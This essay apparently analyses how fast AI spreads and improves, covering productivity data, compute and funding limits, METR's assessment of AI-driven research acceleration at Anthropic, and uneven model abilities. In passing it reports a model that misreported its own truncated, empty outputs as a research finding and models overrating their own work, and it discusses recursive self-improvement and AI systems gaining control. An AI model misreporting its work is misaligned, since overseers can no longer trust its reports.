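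The last measure in the chain is output per hour worked, the outcome that matters most for growth. The Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in November that output per hour in US businesses outside farming was 2.1% higher in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier. That growth rate was at the low end of its range over the previous two years. The series cannot separate the effect of AI from other influences on productivity, and it omits the hidden investment.

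If the Census count were the right measure of adoption, AI would be a quarter of the way along its adoption curve, and a fast-spreading technology eventually worth 50% of output would be adding 3.7 points a year to productivity growth. Total productivity growth is only 2.1%. So AI is spreading slowly, or its eventual effect is well below 50%, or the share of firms using AI greatly overstates how deeply they use it. Gallup's figures support the last explanation but don't rule out the others. If the true depth of use is closer to 1% than to 25%, the productivity figures are consistent with either fast or slow spread.

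AI should spread first in software, since programmers took to it early and can check its work by running it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., July 2026) followed 802 developers at a firm that had ordered them to double their output with AI. The number of proposed code changes per developer doubled, and the share of changes later reversed did not rise. That is an impressive result, but it comes from one firm. Developers under such an order may divide their work into smaller pieces, and a count of code changes doesn't show whether the product improved.

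Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and that downloads did not rise to match (summarised by MIT Sloan in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, September 2026). Most of the gain was lost before release, and more was lost between release and use, as Narayanan and Kapoor's stages would suggest. However, downloads are an imperfect measure of value. They miss software that companies write for their own use, and better versions of existing programs may benefit current users without attracting new ones.

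### Four objections

ChatGPT reached 100 million users in about two months, and 40% of US adults had used generative AI within two years of the first mass-market product, compared with 20% for the personal computer within three years. Many people therefore find it implausible that AI will spread slowly. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that access is different from use. ChatGPT apparently took another year to go from 100 million users to 200 million. Almost a year after OpenAI released its "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of users used them on any given day. A personal computer also cost far more than a free chatbot, so buying one showed more commitment. They concede that AI's arrival feels different for a real reason, because high prices and slow connections gave people years to get used to the internet, while each new AI feature appears at once and people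 have to decide how to respond.

*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critique from 2026, argues that the personal computer is the wrong comparison. It prefers search engines, social media and smartphones, which took years to take off, and adds that surveys of adults miss the heavy use of AI inside companies' own software. The objection to the precedent is fair, but the critique's alternatives spread mostly among consumers, who could start using them without reorganising an institution such as a hospital. Its author thinks Narayanan and Kapoor are closer to right than wrong about the labour market of 2035, and objects mainly that a slow transformation can still be unlike any before it.

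Observers of everyday life mostly expect AI to spread slowly. *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption* (2026), by a scholar of technology studies in the newsletter How to Think About Technology, describes adoption so far as "totally normal", with early users showing others what is possible and most people waiting until something is plainly useful. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert is far more optimistic about the technology and expects it to become as fundamental as electricity to knowledge work, but in *When will average people feel AI's impact?* (2026) he still places AI in the first half-decade of a 50-year diffusion.

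A second objection is that no earlier technology could help with its own adoption. An electric motor could not redesign the factory, but an AI can write the software that connects it to a firm's old systems and teach the staff to use it. Some people expect AI to help overcome political obstacles too. In *Intelligence is not the main bottleneck*, Teslo (2026) recalls telling an AI company employee that regulation and clinical trials would hold medicine back more than ever. She compared medicine to housing, which has become more expensive than ever despite decades of better building technology, for lack of political will. The employee answered that AI would soon be "hyperpersuasive". Persuasion might change the rules, but it would not make patients in a trial respond to a drug any sooner.

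Science is a useful test of how quickly AI spreads, because researchers are eager to use it and have few customers to persuade. *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* (Gamble, 2026) describes a study by Google and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that included a survey of 637 American and British researchers. They reported saving about seven hours a week with AI, yet nearly half had a growing backlog of untested hypotheses. *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* (Hall) reports that, in the same study, AI helped much less with laboratory experiments. The time savings are the researchers' own estimates, and an AI developer co-led the study, but a backlog is what we would expect if AI sped up one step and not the next, which growth theory calls a weak link. AI will probably speed up the writing, coding and teaching involved in adoption more than it speeds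 up getting permission, physical testing or reaching agreement among people with different interests.

Competition should also speed up diffusion. A firm that delays while its rivals cut their costs will lose customers, and new firms can build themselves around AI from the start, with no old procedures to replace. Lambert thinks AI is already the best tool ever for starting small online businesses. But factory owners in 1900 also had competitors, and electrification still took decades. The J-curve model helps explain why. Brynjolfsson and colleagues assume that faster adjustment is more expensive, so a firm cannot quickly copy a rival's accumulated changes, even if it knows exactly what they are. Competition is also weak in hospitals, courts, schools and government. Opposing lawyers do compete fiercely, but Narayanan and Kapoor expect both sides to use part of the gain from AI to produce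 more documents, leaving neither client better off. Competition therefore probably makes diffusion uneven, with software and online services years ahead of medicine and law.

The last objection is that slow diffusion doesn't limit an AI company that uses its own systems to build better ones, because it needs no outside adopters, clinical trials or retrained accountants. METR, an independent evaluator, found that the pace of capability gains at the AI company Anthropic had doubled by October 2026, and staff there reported informally that internal tools made researchers twelve times as productive. In *Research acceleration runs into physical compute limits*, O'Shei (2026) replies that faster coding moves the bottleneck to experiments, which still need computing time, electricity and clean data. The gap between the reported twelvefold gain in productivity and the twofold gain in the pace of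 progress is consistent with that reply. O'Shei also notes that the public version of METR's report omits most of the evidence METR found most informative.

Narayanan and Kapoor answer that AI's benefits and risks come from deploying it, so faster progress in the laboratory changes little until people outside adopt its products. This is persuasive as a forecast of economic growth, but less so about control over the direction of events. A few companies, or the systems they had built, might gain that control while most firms were still running pilot projects. Narayanan and Kapoor concede in a footnote to their restatement that they are more likely to be wrong if recursive self-improvement is achieved.

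## Could AI capabilities stop improving for decades?

Slow adoption would delay the effects of AI even if the technology kept improving. People who expect the technology itself to stop improving usually argue that progress uses up resources at an unsustainable pace. Developers have improved AI largely by using more computing power, which takes chips, electricity and money. They also need training data, and algorithms that achieve more with the same computing power.

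### How long the inputs can keep growing

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) compiled data on 500 machines from 2019 to 2025. Performance doubled every nine months, while hardware costs and power needs doubled every year. The leading machine in March 2025, xAI's Colossus, contained $7 billion of hardware and needed 300 megawatts. If cost and power kept doubling every year, the leading machine of 2030 would cost about $220 billion and need nearly 10 gigawatts. By 2035 it would cost $7 trillion and need 300 gigawatts, more than half the average electricity consumption of the United States.

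Growth across the industry has already slowed from its peak. The research group Epoch AI estimates that the computing capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, compared with roughly sixfold in 2023, just after the release of ChatGPT. Growth may have slowed further, but the evidence is not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between generations of chips. The largest sites are growing faster than the total. According to Epoch AI, the record for computing capacity in a single data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

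Money may run short before electricity does. If the cost of training the best model tripled every year, a training run that cost $1 billion at the start would cost $1 trillion after about 6.3 years and $9 trillion two years later. The entire US economy produces a little over $30 trillion a year. If the cost only doubled each year, it would take ten years to reach $1 trillion.

Companies are already stretching their finances. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* includes a June 2026 projection that the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter. They would then have to draw on savings, borrow or sell shares. According to Mowshowitz (2026) in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Anthropic has committed to spend roughly $800 billion on computing power and has $131 billion in hand. Such commitments make sense only if revenue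 keeps growing rapidly. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2 times in 2024, 4.7 times in 2025 and at an annualised rate of eight times in early 2026. Anthropic's growth then slowed in the third quarter, though Mowshowitz expects it to pick up again.

Data looked like the tightest limit a few years ago. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos et al., 2024) estimated that developers would exhaust the stock of public human-written text between 2026 and 2032. That period has begun without a stall, partly because developers found another source of training data. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many problems and learns from the attempts that a checker accepts, so it generates much of its own training material. Epoch AI found that "reasoning" models, which rely heavily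 on this method, improved two to three times as fast as other models on three measures of capability, although a fourth showed no acceleration. Some of that gain may be a one-off, because once reinforcement learning takes up most of a training budget, it can grow only as fast as the budget. Reinforcement learning also works best where answers are easy to check, which is one reason AI's abilities are so uneven.

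Improving algorithms has no comparable cost, but each improvement tends to take more work than the last. Companies have kept up by hiring more researchers and giving them more chips for experiments, but neither the number of researchers nor the number of chips can grow at the present rate for long.

*The case for AGI by 2030* (Todd, 2025) draws two scenarios from these limits. The inputs can probably keep growing at roughly the present pace until about 2030. Before then, AI may become good enough to do most AI research itself, or to earn the trillions that further growth would cost. If it does neither, progress slows sharply in the early 2030s. On this view, the chance of a breakthrough in any given year is unusually high now and will fall later.

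In the data from Pilz and colleagues, the performance of the leading machines grew about 2.5-fold a year while their cost doubled, so each dollar bought about 26% more computing power each year. If spending stopped growing and chips kept improving at that rate, performance would double every three years instead of every nine months. Thirty years of this would still bring a thousandfold increase, which took seven and a half years at the old pace. The spending limit alone therefore can't produce a plateau that lasts for decades. For that, either chips would also have to stop improving or extra computing power would have to stop making AI better, and researchers would have to fail to find better algorithms.

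### The feedback loop

Recursive self-improvement is the main reason AI progress might not stall. AI that does AI research adds to the research effort without new hires, and every improvement in AI adds more. Whether this loop sustains itself depends on how quickly new ideas get harder to find. Economists and forecasters express this as *r*, the number of times the efficiency of AI software doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Software that is twice as efficient does the same work with half the computing power.

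Suppose that AI does all the research and its hardware stays the same. When software efficiency doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so research proceeds twice as fast. But the next doubling requires 2^(1/*r*) times as much research as the last. Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/*r*) ÷ 2 times as long as the one before. If the first takes 12 months, the next four take the following times.

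| *r* | First doubling | Second | Third | Fourth | Fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12 months | 8.5 | 6.0 | 4.2 | 3.0 |
| 1.2 | 12 months | 10.7 | 9.5 | 8.5 | 7.6 |
| 1 | 12 months | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 0.8 | 12 months | 14.3 | 17.0 | 20.2 | 24.0 |
| 0.5 | 12 months | 24 | 48 | 96 | 192 |

If *r* is above one, research speeds up faster than ideas get harder to find, and progress accelerates. If *r* is below one, progress slows but never quite stops. With *r* at 0.5, the fifth doubling takes 16 years. With *r* at 2, the formula gives infinitely many doublings in less than three and a half years. That is impossible, because there must be a limit to what software can get out of a given chip. So *r* must eventually fall below one, but it is unclear how capable AI would be by then.

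Nobody has measured *r* well. Davidson and Houlden's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) used a range from 0.4 to 3.6, with a median of 1.2. That range is consistent with either a very rapid acceleration or a quick slowdown.

Much of the disagreement is about experiments. AI researchers, human or artificial, have to test their ideas, which takes computing power that better software does not create. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) uses a simple model in which labour and experiments matter equally and research effort is the square root of their product. Doubling labour alone then raises effort by only 41%, or half a doubling. If *r* were 1.6 when labour and experiments grew together, it would be 0.8 when only labour grew, and the loop would fade.

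Other models are stricter because they treat experiments as a bottleneck. Say that waiting for experiments takes 30% of the time on a typical project, and AI can speed up only the other 70%. If AI makes labour ten times as fast, research goes 2.7 times as fast in this model and 3.2 times as fast in Cotra's, so the two are hard to tell apart. If labour becomes a hundred times as fast, research goes ten times as fast in Cotra's model but only 3.3 times as fast in the stricter one, which is close to its maximum. A bottleneck in experiments could therefore be hard to detect until AI had taken over most of the work.

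### What METR found at Anthropic

The best evidence on whether the loop has started is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent eleven weeks at the company, interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power and headcount. They found that progress on well-specified tasks was about twice as fast as it had been from March 2024 to October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's version of an index combining many benchmarks had climbed 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, but that other causes had probably mattered more in late 2025.

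*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR's staff were confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, and that they found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. If they are right, AI's contribution to AI research is already making up for some of the slowdown in chip growth.

But the estimate is fragile. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other developers' models. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks. Most of the evidence concerns tasks with clear answers. METR also acknowledges that much of the evidence Anthropic kept out of the public version had several plausible interpretations. Mowshowitz (2026),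 in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone looking only at publicly released models could reasonably see one jump in capability and no lasting change in the pace of progress. The acceleration becomes clear once the data include models Anthropic has kept for internal use.

Anthropic has reached a similar conclusion in a different way. Its safety policy sets a threshold for a doubling of the pace of AI progress, so that one year brings as much as two would have before. AI must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must look likely to lead to even greater acceleration. On 10 November, the company announced in a filing for its planned share sale that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) explains that the policy applies if Anthropic observes or expects such a doubling, and that the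 company based its decision on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. The filing doesn't identify those models or give a date. One day earlier, Anthropic had judged that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold by itself and did not seem close to replacing the company's research staff.

The announcement is therefore partly a forecast by a company whose business plan depends on it coming true. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) makes it more credible, concluding that Anthropic's models had plausibly crossed the threshold by mid-July. Zinner adds that figures in the private version of Anthropic's August report implied a speed-up of 1.97 times, although most of the researchers involved at both organisations leaned towards thinking that the company had not crossed the threshold by then.

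Doubling the overall pace of progress requires a much larger increase in each researcher's output, because training compute and experiments have not sped up. Estimates vary widely. In a July note, METR (2026) put the necessary increase at about 3.5 times. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* offers a guess from April that a fourfold speed-up of labour would make progress only 1.75 times as fast. Cotra estimates around ten times, partly because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, and notes that this is close to the twelvefold gain that Anthropic's staff reported informally.

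In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) uses the same evidence to revise his view of the loop, which he breaks into three steps: better AI supplies more research labour, more labour raises total research effort, and more effort produces better AI. He now thinks the first step is much stronger than he had believed, the second is stronger, and the third is slightly stronger. Progress doubled while the growth of computing power did not accelerate, and he thinks this rules out the strictest bottleneck views that some economists hold. He still finds it plausible that experiments will limit the process later, and he gives no new figure for *r*.

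Even a year of doubled progress could not establish that figure. Adding a lot of AI labour to a field speeds it up for a while whatever *r* is, because effort jumps before the easier ideas run out. In the table above, the second doubling takes 10.7 months if *r* is 1.2 and 14.3 months if it is 0.8. Benchmark scores are too noisy to reveal such a difference quickly.

Some forecasters have nonetheless changed their minds substantially. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that everyone on the team behind the AI 2027 scenario now expects a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, assuming no deliberate slowdown. This is roughly the point at which a company would rather have its AI researchers and no human ones than the world's best human researchers and no AI. Before METR's report, even the most bullish team member had given such an AI only a 50% chance of arriving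 before 2029. Mowshowitz cites another forecaster, Ryan Greenblatt, who had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. The case for expecting less of AI research has weakened in 2026, but forecasts that move by more than a year because of one report are not firmly grounded either.

### Engineering and judgement

The measurements at Anthropic show how fast models are improving, but not which parts of research AI can do. Two studies directly tested which parts it can do and reached nearly opposite results.

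In *TasteVal* (October 2026), Jaffe and Sherburn gave AI models eight open-ended AI research tasks. The models designed experiments, a fixed coding agent ran them, and the models drew the conclusions. Claude Opus 5.5 used computing power for experiments 2.3 times as efficiently as the best human attempt on each task, from a pool of 24 experts. The models' efficiency by this measure had doubled about every three months since December 2025. This matters a lot if experiments are the bottleneck, because choosing them well has much the same effect as having more chips to run them on.

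*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor et al., 2026), part of an evaluation programme called CRUX, tested something closer to a whole research project. An agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 was given the central questions of two unpublished papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One paper was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when tables of data no longer resemble a model's training data. For each question, the agent had six days, $3,000 of model use and a separate budget for chips. The researchers then graded the agent's papers as conference reviewers would. On a scale of one to six, they gave one of the agent's papers a two and the other a one.

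The agents did all the engineering without help. They debugged rented machines, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. Of eleven collaborators who had predicted the outcome, nine had expected the agents to get stuck on errors. The failures were in judgement. The agents began with sensible hypotheses, close to the original authors', but dropped them after small, weak tests. One had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. When AI reviewers criticised the drafts, the agents added caveats instead of trying something else, and both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. A repeat of one experiment with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed in much the same ways.

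Two papers are a tiny sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written them. The models are also several releases old, whereas TasteVal tested a newer one, but that may not explain the whole gap. TasteVal's tasks allowed a numerical comparison with human experts, but a research paper also requires someone to decide which evidence would settle the question and when an answer is good enough.

*Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (October 2026) provides similar but weaker evidence, because it relies on AI reviewers, which are a poor substitute for experts. Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Meta's Muse Wonder rated five papers by autonomous agents. Both scored the papers fairly high for correctness and lower for novelty, the same weakness the human graders found. Gemini rated all five good enough for a workshop, Muse Wonder's assessment was less certain, and neither clearly recommended any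 of them for the main programme of a conference.

Whether this weakness holds back AI progress depends on how much of the work at leading companies is open-ended research and how much is steadily improving a known score, which Kirgis and colleagues say they do not know. If most of it is improving known scores, AI can already do much of what is needed, and METR's figures are unsurprising. If progress depends on occasional new ideas like those that produced reasoning models, human judgement could limit it for years after the engineering is automated. That limit might also end quickly, because the AI reviewers in the CRUX experiments identified many of the same faults as the human experts. If they can reliably tell good research from bad, developers could train agents to produce work that the reviewers rate highly. But every paper in the experiments was poor, so the reviewers may simply have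 been rejecting everything.

### When a stall could still come

No stall is visible in late 2026. Even the lowest of METR's estimates, 1.1 times the old pace, is a slight acceleration. But a stall would not be obvious at once. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the skills that matter most for AI research are improving rapidly but becoming harder to measure. When models can do nearly every task in a test, their scores level off whether or not they are still improving.

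The earliest plausible cause of a stall is financial. If revenue is lower than expected while spending exceeds cash flow, companies may cut their investment within a year or two. AI would then level off not far above today's systems, which can often complete software tasks that take a skilled person a day. The stall would probably be temporary, because the data centres would still exist, chips would get cheaper, and other investors could resume the work.

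A longer stall is more likely to begin around 2030, when the inputs reach their limits. If the leading machines keep growing 2.5 times a year until the end of 2030, they will be about forty times as powerful as today's, and the algorithms will have improved too. Progress would fade at that stage only if AI still depended on people for the judgement that the CRUX agents lacked, and either *r* was below one or experiments limited the pace of research. AI systems could probably by then do most well-specified computer work better and more cheaply than people.

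A stall that then lasts for decades is harder to explain. Companies and governments could use vast numbers of AI systems capable of engineering work to look for a way forward, and would pay almost nothing in wages. More engineering would not help much if progress depended on a new idea, and ideas do get harder to find in most fields, but the search would only have to succeed once in thirty years to end the plateau.

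Progress could also stall after the loop ended, when software was close to the limit of what its chips allowed. By then AI would already have taken over AI research, and very likely a great deal else, so the plateau would come after a decisive transition. To prevent the transition, progress has to stop while AI still needs human researchers, and if Lifland and colleagues are right, there is about a year in which that could happen.

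## What if AI stays superhuman at some tasks and unreliable at others?

AI that is superhuman at some tasks could keep improving for decades and still be unreliable at others. Companies that used it would still need people to notice its mistakes and do the work it got wrong.

### The jagged frontier

The image of a jagged frontier comes from a 2023 experiment with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group, described by Dell'Acqua and colleagues in *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, which a journal published in 2026. About half the consultants worked on 18 tasks involved in inventing and selling a new product, all suited to GPT-4, the best model available at the time. Consultants with GPT-4 completed 12.2% more tasks than those without it, worked 25.1% faster and produced better answers.

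The other half analysed a business problem using figures and interviews. The researchers had picked this problem because it was beyond GPT-4's abilities, though it looked about as hard as the first group's work. Of the consultants working without AI, 84% got it right, compared with 71% of those using GPT-4 and 60% of those who were also given a short introduction to writing prompts. The answers written with AI scored higher for coherence, even though more of them were wrong.

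Elite professionals could not tell whether a familiar task was within GPT-4's abilities. This finding remains important even though the model is long out of date and its particular failures matter little now.

Ethan Mollick, who co-wrote the study, calls Anthropic's newest public model "Jagged AGI" in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (2026), and thinks its weaknesses now lie more in taste and judgement than in simple errors. He asked it to recreate a notoriously hard literature course that W. H. Auden taught in 1941. The model read Auden's published scholarship and used it to annotate the poems, which would have taken people months, and Mollick found no major errors. But the first version was joyless, and the second was a children's game about ringing bells. Mollick had to point out each problem, which the model then fixed in minutes.

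### Why abilities are uneven

Reinforcement learning favours work that software can grade, such as computer programs and formal proofs, over questions with no automatic test, such as whether a business strategy is wise. Shu (2026), in *Artificial Jagged Intelligence as Uneven Optimization Energy Allocation*, treats training as a limited budget of changes to a model. Shu proves that if the budget keeps going to the same abilities, the gains stay uneven by at least a certain amount, and that a larger budget with the same narrow aim does not necessarily even them out. The theory also predicts that neglected abilities will recover once developers direct training at them.

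Differences between companies fit this account, because if the nature of the tasks explained everything, all the leading models would be weak in the same places. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that OpenAI's model set a record of 170 on the mathematical part of Epoch AI's capability index but scored 164 on software engineering, against 167 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) reports that a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, came first overall on a November benchmark of commercially valuable work but was still poor at software engineering.

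Uneven data have a similar effect. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) represents the possible tasks as a line. The AI knows the right answer at points scattered randomly along the line. It has to interpolate between them, and its error is largest in the middle of a wide gap. Users don't know where the points are.

Gans compares this to a bridge that alternates between spans of two metres and eight metres. The average span is five metres, but people crossing the bridge are on a long span for 80% of the way, so the average they experience is 6.8 metres (0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8). When the points are scattered at random, the distortion is greater. A typical task then falls in a gap twice as long as the average gap, and users should expect twice the error that a test weighting every gap equally would show.

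Doubling the number of supports cuts the spans to one metre and four metres. The whole bridge is safer, but people still spend 80% of the crossing on the longer spans. Headline scores can therefore climb while users keep running into surprising failures. Under this model, AI could still become reliable enough. Expected error is inversely proportional to the density of known points, so a task that tolerates only a tenth of the error needs ten times the density, which may be expensive but is possible.

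Gans's users would benefit long before that if they could see where the AI was reliable, because they could use it there and do the rest themselves. Today's models differ greatly in how much they help users see this. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis measures how often a model guesses when it does not know a fact. At maximum effort, GPT-6.2 Astra guessed on 59% of the questions it could not answer correctly, the firm reported in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* (November 2026). The figure for Google's Gemini 4 Argon was 4%, according to its *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...* (October 2026). Argon is close to the best models in general ability, so a model can be capable without guessing often.

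### The arithmetic of reliability

Even a small error rate makes long tasks likely to fail. If an AI gets each step right with probability *p*, and one wrong step spoils the result, it completes an *n*-step task correctly with probability *p*ⁿ.

| Success per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

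A system that gets each step right 99% of the time scores almost the same on a test of single steps as one that gets each step right 99.9% of the time, but on a task of a hundred steps the first usually fails and the second usually succeeds.

Forecasters often measure AI progress by how long a task can be, in human working time, before an AI's success rate falls to 50%. Suppose that length is eight hours, and that the AI is equally likely to go wrong in any minute of the work. To succeed 90% of the time, it would have to stick to tasks of 73 minutes or less. For 99% the limit would be seven minutes, and for 99.9% it would be 42 seconds.

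Real work departs from this formula in two ways. An agent that catches nine in ten of its own mistakes raises its success rate per step from 99% to 99.9%, which is one way the length of feasible tasks can grow very fast. Length may also have little to do with why a task fails. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* finds that AI's success rate is no lower on freelance projects that took professionals longer. AI cannot yet do some jobs that are quick for a professional, such as transcribing music or playtesting a real-time game, but it can finish some coding and digital art in minutes that would take a person hours.

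In an extreme case, an AI might always succeed at half of all tasks and always fail at the other half, whatever their length. It would have a 50% success rate on both eight-hour and five-minute tasks, so giving it shorter tasks would not make it more reliable. A 50% success rate on eight-hour tasks is consistent with this AI and with one that completes seven-minute tasks 99% of the time.

### Proofs and office work in 2026

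Unreliability matters much less in mathematics, because a checker can discard failed proofs. If each attempt at a proof has a 1% chance of success, 500 independent attempts have a better than 99% chance of producing at least one that works. In September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* reported that about 10,000 AI agents had found it in 88 hours. In October, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, open since 1991, and a version that a computer could check followed the next day, according to the company's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*. Without a similar checker for contracts, a law firm that generated 500 versions of one would need a lawyer to find the good one.

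AI models are much less reliable at ordinary office work. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave six models tasks that Epoch AI's staff do, such as designing graphics and planning research, and graded the results as they would a colleague's. The top scorers, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average, and a manager would have rejected or sent back every piece of work. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra limited answer length so tightly that 22% of runs returned no answer. It then reported the missing answers as a key finding about the models it was testing.

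The newer models did no better by the strictest measure. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found in November that none of six models met the standard for employees on any task. The models reused existing ideas, stopped at their first attempts and rated their own output above better human work. However, two Claude models reached the level of a contractor when analysing a data centre.

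This result is less damning than it sounds. Epoch AI had already removed a chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and a test that drops tasks once AI can do them will always show AI failing. GPT-6.2 Astra still averaged 65% in November, the best score at the time. Fable 5.2 scored 82% within weeks, though the two scores are comparable only if the grading was equally strict in both rounds.

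The Remote Labor Index covers a broader range of work: 240 freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis, worth a combined $144,000, according to The Decoder. Human evaluators decide whether the AI's version is at least as good as the one a paid professional delivered. The best agent passed on 2.5% of projects when the index came out. Less than eight months later, the Center for AI Safety reported 15.8% for Claude Fable 5. Some of the gain came from a better set-up, in which a second agent criticised the first one's work. Newer models have since followed Fable 5, so the figure may be out of date.

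Models do much better on a third kind of test, OpenAI's GDPval, which also uses realistic tasks from many occupations. They matched industry experts on it soon after its release. Epoch AI points out that the economic effects nevertheless remained muted, and concludes that the benchmark leaves out part of what real jobs involve.

AI lags further behind in physical work, though the gap has narrowed. Artificial Analysis had general-purpose language models control a simulated humanoid robot in ten tasks (*Can language models drive a humanoid robot?*, November 2026). The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts, a rate that would be unacceptable for a nurse or an electrician.

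### A world of separate services

*Reframing Superintelligence*, a 2019 report by the engineer Eric Drexler for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, argues that superhuman ability need not come from a single agent with its own long-term goals. It describes an economy in which developers build specialised AI systems for particular services, such as translating a document or designing a component, and each works with limited time and resources. AI can still speed up AI research, because some services help to develop others, but no single machine has to redesign itself.

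Drexler expected the services to eventually cover everything people want done. If jaggedness lasted, they would fall short of that. There might be superb services for proving theorems, writing software and proposing new molecules, but no dependable ones for the tasks in between, so people would decide what to ask for, pass the output of one service to the next and check the result.

One of Mollick's experiments suggests what such work might be like. Mollick told Fable 5.2 to start a business that would earn at least $20,000 a year and need no more than 20 minutes of human attention a month. It screened 22 ideas, chose a newsletter telling equipment sellers which parks and water projects cities were planning, and read the public agendas of 201 local governments to write the first issues. Mollick stopped it before launch and doubted that it could handle sales and marketing unaided, but thought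 a few hours of human work a week could be enough help.

Checking might take up much more of people's time than that. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that as generating answers becomes almost free, the scarce resource will be checking, which will limit how much value people can get from AI. Someone who needs an hour to check a report properly can approve about eight in a working day, whether AI writes ten or ten thousand. The paper predicts a widening gap between what AI can do and what people can check.

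It also predicts that firms will respond by skipping the checks, since competition rewards whoever deploys first. This is a serious objection to the reassuring idea that experts will supervise the machines. A firm pays for checking when it bears the cost of mistakes, but many mistakes harm customers or the public, or come to light years later. AI could therefore be widely used for tasks it does unreliably, with few people checking its work.

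This future might also be less stable than it looks. If a few hours of human attention a week were enough to run most businesses, AI would be doing nearly all the work, which is most of what a decisive transition means. For people to keep a substantial role, AI would have to be unreliable at many tasks, or at very valuable ones.

### Can the gaps last?

Some gaps in AI's abilities have been closing very quickly. ARC-AGI-3 tests players in unfamiliar game-like environments without explaining the rules. When it appeared in March 2026, people could solve every environment and the best models scored under 1%, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3*. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on a set-up adapted to OpenAI's models. *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that it scored 70.3% on the standard set-up, where Fable 5.2 scored 79%. The adaptation makes the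 100% hard to compare with other scores, but even 79% is a very large gain in eight months.

Other weaknesses have followed the same course. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that models went from struggling to beat the strategy game Slay the Spire to winning over 90% of runs at its basic difficulty in six months. *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (Playground, 2026) reports that robots made no measurable progress on precision tasks in the year to August 2026. In the next three months, the leading system's odds on such tasks rose 21-fold, and general-purpose language models overtook every system designed for robots. Most tasks on real robots remain unsolved, but the year without progress was a poor predictor of the next three months.

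In *AI is not a normal technology*, the blogger theahura (2026) argues that developers can close any gap by paying enough people to be recorded doing the work, then training the next model on the recordings. The same method would work for any new jobs that AI creates. Shu's theory supports this up to a point, since it predicts that abilities improve when developers deliberately train them. A company would be unlikely to do this for a craft with two hundred practitioners, but it would for accountancy, and a world in which only small crafts were left to people would not be jagged in any important sense.

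Recordings are much less useful for rare events. If an emergency arises in one case in 10,000, a developer has to record about a million cases to collect a hundred examples. Simulation can supply emergencies more cheaply, if they resemble real ones. Proving that the AI is safe is also slow. To be 95% confident that a system fails less than once in 10,000 cases, a tester needs about 30,000 cases in a row without a failure, and any substantial change to the system may mean starting again. Difficulties like these slowed self-driving cars but did not prevent them from arriving.

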